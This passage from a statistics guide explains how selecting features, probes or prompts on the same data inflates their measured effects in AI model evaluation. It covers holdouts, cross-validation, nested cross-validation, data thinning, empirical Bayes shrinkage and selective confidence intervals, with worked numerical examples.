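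## How should data be divided between finding a predictor and measuring it?

The simplest design is a *holdout*, in which the evaluator randomly splits one set of prompts into a discovery sample and a validation sample. Each step then has less data. If the evaluator in the running example splits the 2,000 prompts in half, the standard error of each effect rises from 1.8 points to 2.5. The chance of finding a feature with a true effect of 5 points falls from 80% to 51%, and the chance that the feature passes the test in both halves is 26%.

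An evaluator who can get more prompts from the same source avoids this loss by using all 2,000 prompts for the search and collecting the validation sample afterwards. They then have to decide how many new prompts to collect.

### How large should the validation sample be?

To have 80% power at the 5% level, the true effect has to be $1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80$ standard errors from zero. The first number is the cut-off for significance, and the extra 0.84 puts 80% of the possible estimates above it. With $n$ prompts that have the feature and $n$ that don't, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.32/n}$. Setting the effect $\beta$ equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for $n$ gives

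$$n = \frac{2.80^2 \times 0.32}{\beta^2}$$

For a true effect of 2 points, $n = 2.509/0.02^2 \approx 6{,}270$, so the evaluator needs about 12,500 prompts in total.

Suppose they plan with the discovery estimate instead. A 2-point feature that passes the test has an average estimate of 4.5 points, which gives $n = 2.509/0.045^2 \approx 1{,}240$, or about 2,500 prompts. The real power of that study is much lower than 80%:

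$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.32}{1240}} \approx 0.0161, \qquad \frac{0.02}{0.0161} \approx 1.24, \qquad \Phi(1.24 - 1.96) \approx 0.24$$

The evaluator would fail to confirm a real effect about three times out of four. A safer plan starts from the smallest effect that would change what the developer does, which doesn't depend on the discovery sample.

The evaluator already knows which direction to expect, so a one-sided test at the 5% level is reasonable and needs about 9,900 prompts. Testing ten features on the same prompts, with a Bonferroni correction, takes about 21,300 if each feature is present in about half of them, which is far fewer than ten separate studies would need. If only a tenth of ordinary prompts have a feature, a random sample has to be almost three times as large, but the evaluator can now collect equal numbers of prompts with and without it instead. Estimating an effect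 to within 1 point, with 95% confidence, takes about 24,600 prompts.

### New answers or new prompts?

Rerunning the model on the old prompts usually takes much less work than writing new ones, but it's a weaker test because the chance error from the choice of prompts stays the same. Let $r$ be the share of the variance in single pass/fail results that comes from differences between prompts. If both rounds use one answer per prompt, a retest on the old prompts keeps a share $r$ of the original inflation.

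Broadwater and Broadwater's safety prompts suggest how large $r$ can be. Their less safe model failed on 7.5% of answers. With five answers per prompt, it failed at least once on 13.5% of the prompts. It would have done so on about 32% if every prompt had carried the same risk, so the failures were concentrated in certain prompts. If the prompts' failure rates follow a beta distribution (a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1), these figures imply an $r$ of about 0.6. At that $r$, the 2-point feature would average 3.5 points when retested with new answers to the old prompts and 2 points on new prompts.

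Extra answers are still useful on new prompts, because they make each prompt's result more precise. With $m$ answers per prompt, the number of prompts needed is multiplied by $r + (1-r)/m$. When $r$ is 0.6, ten answers per prompt reduce the number of prompts needed from 12,500 to about 8,000, but require 80,000 answers in total. More answers per prompt can't reduce the number of prompts below about 7,500.

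### Keeping related prompts together

Many evaluators create prompts by filling in a template, such as "What is the capital of ___?", with different names. Splitting these prompts at random causes the same problem as splitting a family of models. Suppose each template has ten prompts, and the errors of two prompts from the same template have a correlation of 0.2. A random split into halves puts about five of the ten in each half. For a feature that all ten share, the errors in the two halves have a correlation of

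$$\frac{0.2}{0.2 + 0.8/5} \approx 0.56$$

so the validation estimate keeps more than half of the inflation. As with model families, the evaluator should hold out whole templates and use a larger validation sample. By the earlier formula, templates of ten multiply the 12,500 prompts by $1 + 9 \times 0.2 = 2.8$, which makes about 35,000.

*Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) gives the general rule that evaluators should hold out whatever will be new when people use the predictor. Holding out names is enough if a company always sends its model the same template with new customer names, but the evaluator should hold out whole templates if users write their own questions. The guide shows how much the choice of unit can matter with an invented dataset of brain recordings from 30 people, with 20 segments per person. Splitting the segments at random gives an accuracy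 of 97%, while holding out whole people gives 71%.

Material shared between training and test data can also make a predictor look worse than it is. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, Yen (2026) trained a probe to detect when a text contradicts what a model learned in training. The examples came in pairs, one version with a contradiction and one without. When a random split put one version in the training set and the other in the test set, the probe was tested on a near-copy of an example it had learned with the opposite label. Its accuracy at one layer was 24%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Keeping the pairs together raised it to 56%.

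Grouping doesn't always change the result much. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), a study of probes that detect errors, keeping all versions of a problem together changed the AUC by at most 0.003 in five models. But detection was already close to perfect, so a large drop was unlikely unless the probes had been relying heavily on shared material.

For predictors of whole models' behaviour, the group to keep together may be a model family or a combination of model and task. *Hierarchical Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Transformer Architectures* (2026) kept all training runs of one model on one task together and averaged results across runs that differed only in random seed. This left 20 independent units in one part of the study and 12 in the other, which is a more accurate sample size than the number of runs.

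### Cross-fitting

*Cross-fitting* uses every prompt both to find features and to measure them, whereas a holdout uses each prompt for only one of these purposes. The evaluator searches the first half of the prompts and measures the chosen features on the second half, then swaps the halves and repeats both steps, so features are never measured on the prompts used to choose them. Averaging the two results gives roughly the precision of measuring on all 2,000 prompts.

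The average estimates the expected strength of a feature that the search selects using 1,000 prompts. The two halves may well select different features, and if they do, the average is not an estimate of any single feature's effect.

Keeping only the features that both halves selected is a second round of selection, so the bias returns in full, even though these features seem the most reliable. With 1,000 prompts in each half, a 2-point feature selected in both would have an average estimate of 6.2 points, compared with 4.5 points from searching and measuring on all 2,000 prompts. The bias is larger because the smaller halves have a higher cut-off.

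Cross-fitting can also help combine predictors without choosing among them. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) trained a probe on nearly every layer of four models and fed all the probes' scores into a final classifier. Each probe's scores on its own training examples would have overstated its accuracy, so the paper trained the classifier only on scores for examples that the probe hadn't seen. It then tested the combined predictor on a separate outer split.

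### Cross-validation and a common mistake

Cross-validation extends the same idea to more than two parts, called folds. With five folds, the researcher fits on four and tests on the fifth, repeating this until each fold has been tested on once, so each search uses 80% of the data instead of half.

Five-fold cross-validation protects against selection bias only if the researcher repeats the search for a predictor within each set of four training folds. A common mistake is to choose features using all the data and then cross-validate only the fitting of their weights, which lets the held-out data influence which features are in the model.

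In the running example, the best of 200 useless features has an expected effect of 4.9 points across all 2,000 prompts. If each of the five folds has equal numbers of prompts with and without the feature, the overall effect is exactly the average of the effects in the folds. Cross-validating a feature chosen on all the prompts therefore gives an average held-out effect of 4.9 points too, even though the feature does nothing. If the evaluator instead repeats the search within each set of four folds, the average effect in the held-out folds is zero.

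Combining several features makes the result more misleading. Suppose the 348,160 neurons in the model from the earlier section are all independent of one another and unrelated to hallucination. A researcher picks the 20 neurons with the strongest links to hallucination in 1,000 answers, half of them hallucinated, and adds up their activities, reversing the sign where the link is negative. The expected AUC of this score in the held-out folds is about 0.80, although its true AUC is 0.5.

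Baygin and colleagues apply the same rule to every step that learns from data, including rescaling, filling in missing values and choosing a threshold. Steps that don't use the labels, such as Enkhbayar's initial filtering by average activation, matter much less than those that do.

### Nested cross-validation

A probe usually involves further choices, such as which layer to use and how many neurons to keep. If the researcher tries 20 combinations in ordinary cross-validation and reports the best score, that score has the usual inflation of a winner. *Nested cross-validation* puts these choices in an inner loop and the measurement in an outer one:

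1. Divide the data into five outer folds, with related prompts in the same fold.
2. Set one outer fold aside and divide the remaining data into five inner folds, again keeping related prompts together.
3. For each combination of settings, choose the features and fit the probe on four inner folds, then score it on the fifth. Rotate through all five and average the scores.
4. Take the combination with the best average. Choose the features and fit the probe again on all the data outside the outer fold, and score it once on that fold.
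5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the other outer folds and combine the five sets of results.

With $K_o$ outer folds, $K_i$ inner folds and $L$ combinations, nested cross-validation takes $K_o(K_i L + 1)$ fits. For 20 combinations and five folds in each loop, that is 505 fits, compared with 100 for ordinary cross-validation. The extra computation is negligible for simple probes but can be substantial for large models. According to *RobustModelMaker* (2026), earlier experiments found that nesting removes the inflation but makes the estimate noisier. The inflation was worst with sample sizes in the low hundreds and grew with the number of combinations.

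How much the outer loop matters depends on the search. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) chose among only 12 layers, and picking the layer on the test data raised accuracy by an average of 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task. *LLM-Based Embeddings for Program Analysis and Optimization* (2026) found a larger difference when classifying small programs. Its highest accuracy was 92.1% under nested cross-validation, but 95.0% when it reported the inner loop's best score as the result. On a second set of labels, the figures were 88.4% and 92.3%.

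These increases probably come mainly from reporting a winner's own score. The paper presents them as evidence of leakage between related programs, but both methods used random splits that could put the same program on both sides. The researchers later held out whole groups of programs, which deals with the leakage as well.

Nested cross-validation estimates how well the whole procedure works, including the choice of settings, which can differ between outer folds. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) tested whether a probe can predict, before a model writes a program, whether the program will be correct. It repeated the procedure over 50 random splits of 444 tasks. Layer 30 was chosen most often, but in only 16 of the splits, and layer 29 was chosen in 13. The reported score is therefore for the procedure of choosing a layer and training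 a probe on it, and a probe fixed at layer 30 could do slightly better or worse.

To get the final predictor, the researcher runs the inner loop once more on all the data. The outer loop's score is the best available estimate of that predictor's performance, though it is probably a little low because each outer fit used only 80% of the data. If the researcher fixed every choice beforehand, a simple holdout would be enough.

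### Repeated splits

The result of any split depends partly on which prompts fall in which part. Averaging over repeated splits reduces this chance variation, but it cannot remove the variation that comes from which prompts were collected. For a feature fixed in advance, the average over all possible half-splits equals the estimate from the full 2,000 prompts, which has a standard error of 1.8 points.

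The benefit of repeating the split therefore levels off quickly. In simulations with 500 test questions, *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* found that going from one split to five made confidence intervals 22% narrower, while going from five to ten made them only another 4% narrower. The spread of results across splits also isn't a valid standard error, because all the splits reuse the same prompts. If every split puts related prompts on both sides, the results can agree closely and all be wrong.

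### SIREN: measuring a search for prompts

*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* uses repeated splits in a protocol called SIREN, designed for developers who search automatically for a better prompt or program. After such a search, a developer might ask how well the winning prompt will do on new questions. They might also ask how well the search itself works, meaning how good a prompt they should expect if they ran it again with the same budget $B$ and used whatever it returned. The paper defines this second quantity as

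$$\theta(B) = E\big[\mu(W^{\text{new}}, \hat a(B; D))\big]$$

where $D$ is the set of questions used in the search, $\hat a(B; D)$ is the prompt that the search returns, and $\mu$ is its expected score on a new question $W^{\text{new}}$. The average covers different sets of search questions as well as different new questions. The winner's score on the questions that selected it answers neither of the developer's questions.

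SIREN estimates something narrower than $\theta(B)$, because it starts after one search has finished and doesn't rerun it. It works as follows:

1. Freeze the shortlist of candidate prompts that the search produced.
2. Take a pool of questions that the search didn't use, and divide it at random into a scoring half and a held-out half.
3. Give each candidate a weight based on its accuracy $s_k$ in the scoring half. The weight is $e^{s_k/\tau}$ divided by the sum of that quantity over all candidates, so better candidates get more weight.
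4. Average the candidates' accuracies in the held-out half, using those weights.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with new random splits (ten in the main experiments) and average the results.
6. Calculate a confidence interval with a bootstrap over the questions.

The bootstrap first estimates how much each question contributes to the result. A question affects the result directly when it is in the held-out half, and indirectly, by changing the weights, when it is in the scoring half. Each bootstrap draw multiplies every question's contribution (minus the average contribution) by a random number from a standard normal distribution and adds up the products. The spread over 2,000 draws gives the interval. Resampling the splits instead would miss the uncertainty that comes from which questions were chosen.

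#### What the simulations found

One simulation gave every candidate the same true accuracy of 59.6% and tested them on 500 questions. The best candidate's measured accuracy was 1.5 points too high with 3 candidates, 3.1 with 10 and 4.0 with 50, while SIREN's error was never more than 0.3 points. When one system had 50 candidates and an equally good one had 3, the system with 50 had the higher best score 94% of the time. SIREN never found a difference between the two systems, but it was held to a stricter standard, because a difference counted only if their confidence intervals did not overlap.

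In another simulation, SIREN's 95% intervals contained the true value 93.9% to 95.9% of the time, with pools of 100 to 2,000 questions. When the researchers chose the single best candidate in each split instead of weighting the candidates, coverage fell to 89.8% for candidates of slightly different quality. The best candidate then changes from split to split, and the bootstrap does not capture the extra variation.

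#### What the MMLU-Pro experiments found

The researchers then ran real prompt searches for 11 open models on the mathematics and law questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to the MMLU exam benchmark. They used random search and DSPy, a tool that optimises prompts automatically, with four budgets each. The table shows the average distance, in percentage points, between each reported score and a reference value. For the middle column, they chose the best prompt on half of the pool, scored it on the other half, and averaged the results over ten such splits.

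| Subject and search | Winner's own score | Best prompt, held-out score | SIREN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, random search | +3.06 | +2.25 | −0.01 |
| Mathematics, DSPy | +1.43 | +0.67 | −0.05 |
| Law, random search | +1.90 | +1.17 | +0.08 |
| Law, DSPy | +1.01 | +0.08 | −0.20 |

These figures make the winner's own score look much more biased than it is. The reference value is the accuracy of SIREN's weighted mixture of prompts, and the experiments set $\tau$ to 1, which makes the weights almost equal. For example, if one of ten prompts has an accuracy of 40% and the other nine have 30%, the best prompt gets a weight of only 10.9% and the mixture's accuracy is 31.1%. A developer would normally use the best prompt rather than pick one almost at random. Most of the 3.06 points in the first row is probably a real difference between the best prompt and an average one.

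The first two columns allow a fairer comparison because both follow the rule of using the best prompt. They differ by 0.7 to 0.9 points, but selection bias should account for less than that on average, because the held-out method also has only half as many questions for choosing the prompt. The paper's own check, which compared each method's estimate with fresh-data performance under that method's own rule, is consistent with this. The average error was 0.22 points for the winner's score and 0.24 for SIREN. Each method was right in 165 of 176 cases about whether the tuned prompts beat the default.

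The simulations show that a long search among equally good prompts can seriously inflate the winner's score, but the real experiments don't show that SIREN was more accurate than that score. A developer who plans to use the best prompt can choose it on one half of a fresh pool and report its score on the other. SIREN's more distinctive contribution is its intervals, which account for the effect of selection but not for how much the shortlist would vary if the search were run again.

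### When a holdout answers many questions

Repeatedly checking a predictor on a holdout and changing it in response can inflate its measured performance much more than using the holdout once to pick the best candidate. Suppose an evaluator uses a holdout to choose the sign of each of 200 useless, independent features, then adds the signed features into one score. On average, each feature's association with the outcome is about 0.8 standard errors from zero, ignoring direction. The chosen signs make all these associations positive on the holdout, so they add up, while the noise in the score grows only with the square root of the number of features. On the same holdout, the combined score therefore appears to be $0.8 \times \sqrt{200}$, or about 11, standard errors better than chance, while the best single feature would be only 2.75 standard errors above zero.

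*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) describes a *reusable holdout* that limits how much an evaluator can learn about it. In the best-known version, the evaluator can query the holdout only through a program. For each question, the program compares the answers from the discovery sample and the holdout. If they differ by less than a set margin, it returns the discovery answer. Otherwise, it returns the holdout answer with some random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. The program also makes small random changes to the margin to prevent the evaluator from working out its exact value.

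The guarantee comes from *differential privacy*, a technique for protecting personal data. A procedure is differentially private if replacing one record in the data hardly changes the probability of any output. An analyst who sees only such outputs can't tailor a predictor closely to the particular prompts in the holdout. The protection weakens gradually as the number of questions grows, but it holds even if each question depends on earlier answers. (*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), a companion paper, develops the wider theory of such adaptive questions.)

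This method is better at exposing serious overfitting than at measuring effects. With 2,000 prompts in each sample, two estimates of the same effect typically differ by 2.5 points by chance, so the margin has to be larger than that. The method would then often return 4.5 points for a feature with a discovery estimate of 4.5 and a holdout estimate of 2. The evaluator would still need an untouched sample to measure the size of the effect. If new prompts are easy to get, using a fresh batch for each round of decisions is simpler.

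### Splitting each observation instead of the rows

An evaluator cannot always divide a dataset by rows, because they may have only a published table of effects and standard errors, or may want to know which particular prompts in a fixed set are risky. *Data thinning* instead divides each observation into two independent parts, so the evaluator can search for a predictor in one part and measure it on the other. *Data thinning for convolution-closed distributions* (2023) shows how to do this for many common distributions, including the normal, Poisson and gamma.

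For an estimated effect $b$ that follows a normal distribution with known standard error $s$, the evaluator draws a standard normal random number $Z$ and calculates

$$b_1 = b + sZ, \qquad b_2 = b - sZ$$

Both $b_1$ and $b_2$ equal the true effect on average. Their covariance is $s^2 - s^2 = 0$, so they are independent, because they are normal variables. Each has a standard error of $\sqrt{2}\,s$, or 2.5 points in the running example, the same as if the prompts were split in half. The evaluator can use $b_1$ to choose features and report $b_2$, without access to the prompts.

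This depends on using the right standard errors. If the published ones are too small, for example because the calculation ignored shared templates, the two parts remain positively correlated and some of the inflation remains. When features overlap, the random numbers must also have the same correlations as the features' errors, and published tables rarely include those correlations.

*Generalized Data Thinning Using Sufficient Statistics* (2023) proves that no thinning method can divide a single pass/fail result, so an evaluator with one answer per prompt can't use thinning to find which prompts are risky. With ten answers per prompt, they can randomly assign five to each part, pick the prompts with the most failures in the first part and estimate their failure rates from the second. These estimates apply only to the prompts in the set, because both parts contain answers to the same prompts.

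## Can an inflated estimate be corrected without new data?

An evaluator can't always collect new prompts. The failures may be too rare, the developer may have withdrawn the model, or only a table of effects and standard errors may remain from the original study. The evaluator can still try to remove the inflation with one of several methods that use only the original results.

Suppose the top feature out of 200 has an estimated effect of 4.9 points, with a standard error of 1.8. That is a typical result for the best of 200 useless features, but a feature with a true effect of 5 points would look much the same. The estimate alone can't distinguish these cases, so every correction needs more information. That information could be the rule that selected the feature, the estimates for the other 199 features, or an assumption about how large true effects tend to be.

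### Conditional likelihood

An ordinary likelihood compares possible true effects by how probable they make the observed estimate. A *conditional likelihood* asks how probable that estimate is among estimates that pass the significance test. Let $z$ be the estimate and $\mu$ the true effect, both measured in standard errors, and let $c$ be the cut-off. Then

$$L_c(\mu) = \frac{\phi(z-\mu)}{\Phi(\mu-c)+\Phi(-\mu-c)}$$

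The denominator is the power of the test. Dividing by it raises the likelihood of small true effects. The ordinary likelihood is too low for these effects because it doesn't account for selection, since they pass the test only when chance inflates their estimates.

The likelihood is highest at the $\mu$ for which the average passing estimate equals the observed one:

$$\mu + \frac{\phi(c-\mu)-\phi(c+\mu)}{\Phi(\mu-c)+\Phi(-\mu-c)} = z$$

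Trial and error finds $\mu$ quickly, though no formula gives it directly. Here $z$ is 2.74 and $c$ is 1.96. The left side is 2.70 when $\mu$ is 1.8 and 2.77 when $\mu$ is 2.0. It equals 2.74 when $\mu$ is about 1.91. The corrected effect is therefore $1.91 \times 1.79$, or 3.4 points.

*Estimating the Total Number of Susceptibility Variants Underlying Complex Diseases* (So, Yip and Sham, 2010) describes four other versions of the correction. The first uses the mean of the likelihood curve instead of its peak, which gives 3.6 points in this example. The second averages the mean and the peak, which gives 3.5. The third finds the true effect that would make 4.9 the median passing estimate, which is 4.0 points. The fourth is a weighted average of the third result and the raw estimate.

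The peak moves a long way when the raw estimate changes slightly:

| Raw estimate (points) | Corrected estimate (points) |
|---|---|
| 3.6 | 0.9 |
| 4.0 | 1.2 |
| 4.5 | 2.1 |
| 4.9 | 3.4 |
| 5.5 | 4.8 |
| 8.0 | 8.0 |

When the raw estimate moves from 4.5 to 4.9 points, less than a quarter of a standard error, the corrected estimate changes by 1.3 points. The correction is this sensitive because, as described earlier, the average significant estimate changes little with the true effect. It is 4.8 points for a feature with a true effect of 3 points, only 0.3 more than for one with a true effect of 2 points. Conditional likelihood uses this relationship to infer the true effect from the estimate, so a chance difference of 0.3 points in the raw estimate becomes a difference of one point in the corrected one.

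The method can also correct far too much. If a feature has a true effect of 5 points but chance lowers its estimate to 3.6, the method would lower it further, to 0.9. The overcorrection would be worse if the evaluator had decided beforehand to keep only positive effects, because the corrected value would then fall without limit as the raw estimate approached the cut-off.

The method also gives 3.4 points whether the evaluator tested one feature or 200 because, as Forde and colleagues point out, it corrects for the threshold but not for the ranking. A stricter threshold would account for the number of features tested, but the Bonferroni cut-off in this example is 6.6 points, which the feature wouldn't pass. Zhou and Wright make the same objection about the psoriasis study, where eight of the ten markers fell short of the Bonferroni threshold and so had no conditional likelihood at that cut-off.

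### Repeating the selection in a bootstrap

The m-out-of-N bootstrap, described earlier for leaderboards, estimates a winner's inflation by repeating the selection on resampled data. An ordinary bootstrap does the same with resamples as large as the original 2,000 prompts. In each resample, the evaluator picks the top feature and subtracts its effect in the original data from its effect in the resample. The evaluator then subtracts the average difference from the original estimate of 4.9 points.

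If all 200 features are useless and independent, the average difference is about 3.5 points, which leaves a corrected effect of about 1.4 when the correct value is zero. The bootstrap corrects too little because, as with nearly equal models, it treats the chance differences in the original estimates as real. Each resampled effect contains two chance errors of equal size, one from the original sample and one from the resampling, so its standard error is $\sqrt{2} \times 1.79$, or 2.5 points. The largest of the 200 resampled effects will be about 6.9 points, and on average only half of that comes from the resampling. When some features are truly stronger than others, the bootstrap removes a larger share of the inflation. Smaller resamples also reduce the shortfall, but the analyst has to choose their size.

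Forde and colleagues propose a correction that needs only published effects and standard errors. It draws one new value for each feature from a normal distribution centred on its estimate, then re-ranks the features by these values. At each rank, it records how far the new value exceeds the original estimate of the same feature. It then fits a smooth curve to this excess across the ranks and subtracts the curve from the original estimates. One draw per feature is enough for a genome scan, because the curve pools neighbouring ranks among about a million markers. A list of 200 features would probably need many draws.

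Zhou and Wright use a related method, the *projack*, which ranks the features on most of the data and measures them on the rest. It rotates the parts, as in cross-validation, but averages the results by rank instead of by feature. The average for the top rank estimates the expected true effect of whichever feature comes top. This estimate had little bias in simulations with 100 candidates, and the method left the estimate for a truly outstanding candidate almost unchanged. They also tested existing corrections on 68,757 genetic markers from 89 people whom they had labelled as patients or controls at random, so every true effect was zero. An older bootstrap program and most versions of conditional likelihood still left the estimates for the most extreme markers considerably inflated.

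### Empirical Bayes

*Empirical Bayes* uses the whole list of estimates to judge how large true effects usually are. Suppose the true effects follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\tau$, which we can call their spread, and that each estimate adds an independent error with standard deviation $s$. Given an estimate $b$, the probability of a true effect $\beta$ is proportional to

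$$\exp\left(-\frac{(b-\beta)^2}{2s^2} - \frac{\beta^2}{2\tau^2}\right)$$

This is a bell curve in $\beta$. Its centre is where the derivative of the exponent is zero, so that $(b-\beta)/s^2 = \beta/\tau^2$, which gives

$$\hat\beta = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s^2}\,b$$

This is the same fraction that earlier gave the share of a winner's lead that is real. Here $s^2$ is 3.2. If the spread is 1 point, the fraction is $1/4.2$ and the estimate of 4.9 points falls to about 1.2. If the spread is 2 points, the fraction is $4/7.2$ and the estimate falls to about 2.7.

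The correction therefore depends heavily on the spread of the true effects, $\tau$, which the evaluator can estimate from all 200 features. The variance of the estimates should be $\tau^2 + s^2$, where $\tau^2$ comes from true differences and $s^2$ from chance. If the 200 estimates have a standard deviation of 2.05 points, their variance is 4.2. Subtracting the 3.2 due to chance leaves 1.0, so the spread is 1 point. A standard deviation of 2.68 points would imply a spread of 2. If the variance is 3.2 or less, there is no sign of real effects in the data, and the method sets every estimate to zero.

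The calculation has to include the unselected features. Suppose all 200 features are useless and the evaluator uses only the 10 or so that pass the significance test. Their squared estimates average about 18, so the spread would appear to be 3.8 points and the top estimate would fall only to 4.0. Readers can't make this correction if a paper reports only its significant features.

With 200 independent features, the variance of the estimates has a standard error of about 10%. If $\tau^2$ is estimated at 1.0, its true value could then plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 1.8, and the corrected effect anywhere from 0.3 to 1.8 points. Near-duplicate features make both ranges wider.

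Shrinkage can also change the ranking when some features have noisier estimates than others. With a spread of 1 point, an uncommon feature's estimate of 7.5 points, with a standard error of 3.0, shrinks to about 0.8. That is below the 1.2 points for the feature originally estimated at 4.9. Shrinkage thus removes the advantage that imprecise measurements have in a ranking by raw effect.

#### Tweedie's formula

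A normal distribution is a poor description of a list with a few strong features and many useless ones. *Tweedie's formula* works for any distribution of true effects, and it needs only the density of the estimates, $m(b)$, which is the curve that a smoothed histogram of them approximates. Let $g$ be the unknown distribution of true effects and $\phi_s$ the bell curve of the errors. Then $m(b) = \int \phi_s(b-\beta)\,g(\beta)\,d\beta$. The derivative of $\phi_s(b-\beta)$ with respect to $b$ is $\phi_s(b-\beta)$ multiplied by $(\beta-b)/s^2$, so

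$$m'(b) = \frac{m(b)\,\big(E[\beta\mid b]-b\big)}{s^2}$$

and rearranging gives

$$E[\beta \mid b] = b + s^2\,\frac{d}{db}\log m(b)$$

The density falls steeply near the top of a list because high estimates are rare. The derivative is negative there, so the formula lowers the estimate.

*Shrink Responsibly* (2026), a guide to empirical Bayes for economists, explains that only a normal distribution of true effects makes the correction a fixed fraction of the estimate. For a list with many zero effects, the correction is strong for small estimates and mild for large ones. The earlier list, with 10 real features at 5 points and 190 useless ones, shows the difference:

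| Raw estimate (points) | Corrected with a normal distribution | Corrected with the true mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4.9 | 1.4 | 3.5 |
| 7.8 | 2.2 | 5.0 |

The normal version shrinks the estimate for a feature that is almost certainly real from 7.8 points to 2.2, while the mixture version correctly shrinks it to 5.0. A feature estimated at 4.9 points has a 69% chance of being real, so its expected effect is $0.69 \times 5$, or about 3.5 points.

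The evaluator has to estimate the slope of $\log m(b)$, and there are few estimates near the top of a list to do it with. With $s^2$ at 3.2, an error of 0.3 in the slope moves the corrected effect by about 1 point. *Beyond Tweedie's Formula* (2026) shows that the method's extra error depends directly on how far the estimated slope is from the true one. *An Old Look at Empirical Bayes* (2026) raises the more basic objection that Tweedie's formula is exact for a density that some distribution of true effects could produce, but a smoothed histogram may match no such distribution. The usual guarantees for Bayesian estimates then don't apply. If the smoothed curve is wavy, the feature with the higher raw estimate could even get the lower corrected one, which can't happen under any real distribution of effects when the standard errors are equal.

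Forde and colleagues also tested a shortcut that avoids estimating a density. It adjusts each p-value to control the false discovery rate, then converts the adjusted p-value back into an effect. For example, if adjusting for 200 tests raises the top feature's p-value from 0.006 to 0.6, the corresponding effect is 0.9 points.

### Penalised regression

A penalised regression shrinks its coefficients as it fits them. For uncorrelated features on the same scale, it treats each coefficient separately. *Ridge* regression, which uses the L2 penalty, chooses the $\beta$ that minimises $\tfrac12(b-\beta)^2 + \tfrac12\lambda\beta^2$. The *lasso*, which uses the L1 penalty, minimises $\tfrac12(b-\beta)^2 + \lambda|\beta|$. For a positive estimate, the solutions are

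$$\beta_{\text{ridge}} = \frac{b}{1+\lambda}, \qquad \beta_{\text{lasso}} = \max(b-\lambda,\,0)$$

Ridge with $\lambda = s^2/\tau^2$ is the same as empirical Bayes with a normal distribution, so a penalty of 3.2 lowers an estimate of 4.9 points to 1.2. The lasso subtracts a fixed amount, so a penalty of 3.5 points lowers the same estimate to 1.4 and sets every estimate below 3.5 to zero.

The lasso also subtracts 3.5 points from a feature with a solid effect of 8. To avoid this, researchers often use the lasso only to choose features, then fit an ordinary regression to the ones it kept. In this example, the second regression gives 4.9 points again. The penalty then acts only as a cut-off of 3.5 points, and the surviving estimates are as inflated as they would be with any other cut-off at that level. Keeping the penalised coefficients avoids that, but they aren't reliable measures of effect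 size either, because researchers usually choose the penalty to make the whole regression predict well. A penalty of 1 point might do that while reducing the top feature's estimate only from 4.9 to 3.9.

#### Accurate models that promise too much

Shrinkage doesn't protect against inflated estimates when someone uses a model to make decisions and then uses the same kind of model to evaluate them. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows this with a simplified version of a real problem, assigning refugees to cities where they are likely to find work.

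In their example there are two cities, and nearly everyone in the historical data went to city B. In either city, a refugee's outcome is $bx$ plus noise, where $x$ is a personal characteristic and $b$ is a fixed positive number. A regression that allows the effect of $x$ to depend on the city has one coefficient for $x$ and another for $x$ in city B. Since almost everyone was in city B, the data columns for these two terms are nearly identical, and ridge regression splits $b$ evenly between them, giving each a coefficient of $b/2$.

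The resulting model predicts the historical outcomes very well. But it implies that $x$ matters only half as much in city A, so people with a negative $x$ would do better there. An optimiser sends them to A, and the model predicts an average gain of about $0.2b$ over sending everyone to B, when the true gain is zero. Training a second model on separate data doesn't correct the error, because ridge splits the coefficient the same way again.

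Bastani and colleagues then simulated 43 locations in such a way that no assignment could raise expected employment. Standard methods still reported gains of around 60%. Of 55 papers on data-driven decisions that they identified in the journal *Management Science*, 53 estimated the benefits of their decisions from a model in this way, and 35 of those used the very model that had made the decisions. (After the researchers shared their critique, the team behind one refugee-matching study produced new estimates that don't depend on such a model and that support real gains.)

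A developer could make the same mistake by fitting a regression of failures on prompt features, using it to choose a rewrite for each prompt, and then reporting how many failures the regression predicts the rewrites will prevent. The developer could instead measure the reduction by running the model on the rewritten prompts. As Bastani and colleagues acknowledge, the problem doesn't arise when someone compares a short list of options by their measured averages, so it isn't an argument against correcting a single feature's effect.

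### Confidence intervals for a selected effect

The ordinary 95% interval for the top feature runs from 1.4 to 8.4 points. If 200 independent features all had no effect, such an interval for the one with the highest estimate would contain zero, the true effect, less than 1% of the time.

*Simultaneous* intervals account for selection by covering all the candidates at once. For the intervals to contain all 200 true effects in 95% of samples, each must extend 3.66 standard errors in both directions, so the top feature's interval runs from −1.6 to 11.4 points. Whenever all the intervals contain their true effects, the top feature's interval does too, however the evaluator picked that feature. But the interval is wide, and its centre is still the inflated estimate.

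A *conditional* interval takes into account that this feature was selected because it had the largest estimate. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2019), in *Inference on Winners*, start from the distribution of the feature's estimate given that it is the largest. For independent features, this is a bell curve with everything below the second-largest estimate cut off. Their corrected estimate is the value of the true effect that would make the observed estimate the median of this distribution, so it is equally likely to be too high or too low. They find the limits of the interval in a similar way.

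When the runner-up is close, these intervals can become extremely wide, because a true effect far below the cut-off would also produce an estimate just above it on the rare occasions when it passed. Andrews and colleagues therefore also propose a *hybrid* interval, which allots a small part of the permitted 5% error to a simultaneous interval and keeps the conditional interval inside it. The table gives the results for the top feature at 4.9 points, with a tenth of the error allotted to the simultaneous interval.

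| Runner-up's estimate | Conditional estimate | Conditional 95% interval | Hybrid 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 4.0 | −3.9 to 8.3 | −2.4 to 8.4 |
| 4.3 | 1.6 | −15 to 7.9 | −2.6 to 8.0 |
| 4.6 | −2.2 | −35 to 7.4 | −2.6 to 7.5 |

With 200 useless features, the runner-up is typically at about 4.3 points. The hybrid interval stays at a usable length in all three cases, but it always includes zero. *Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) derives a one-sided version that applies the whole error allowance to the lower limit, which suits an evaluator who cares only about how small the effect could be. For a runner-up at 4.3, this raises the limit only from −2.6 to −2.3 points.

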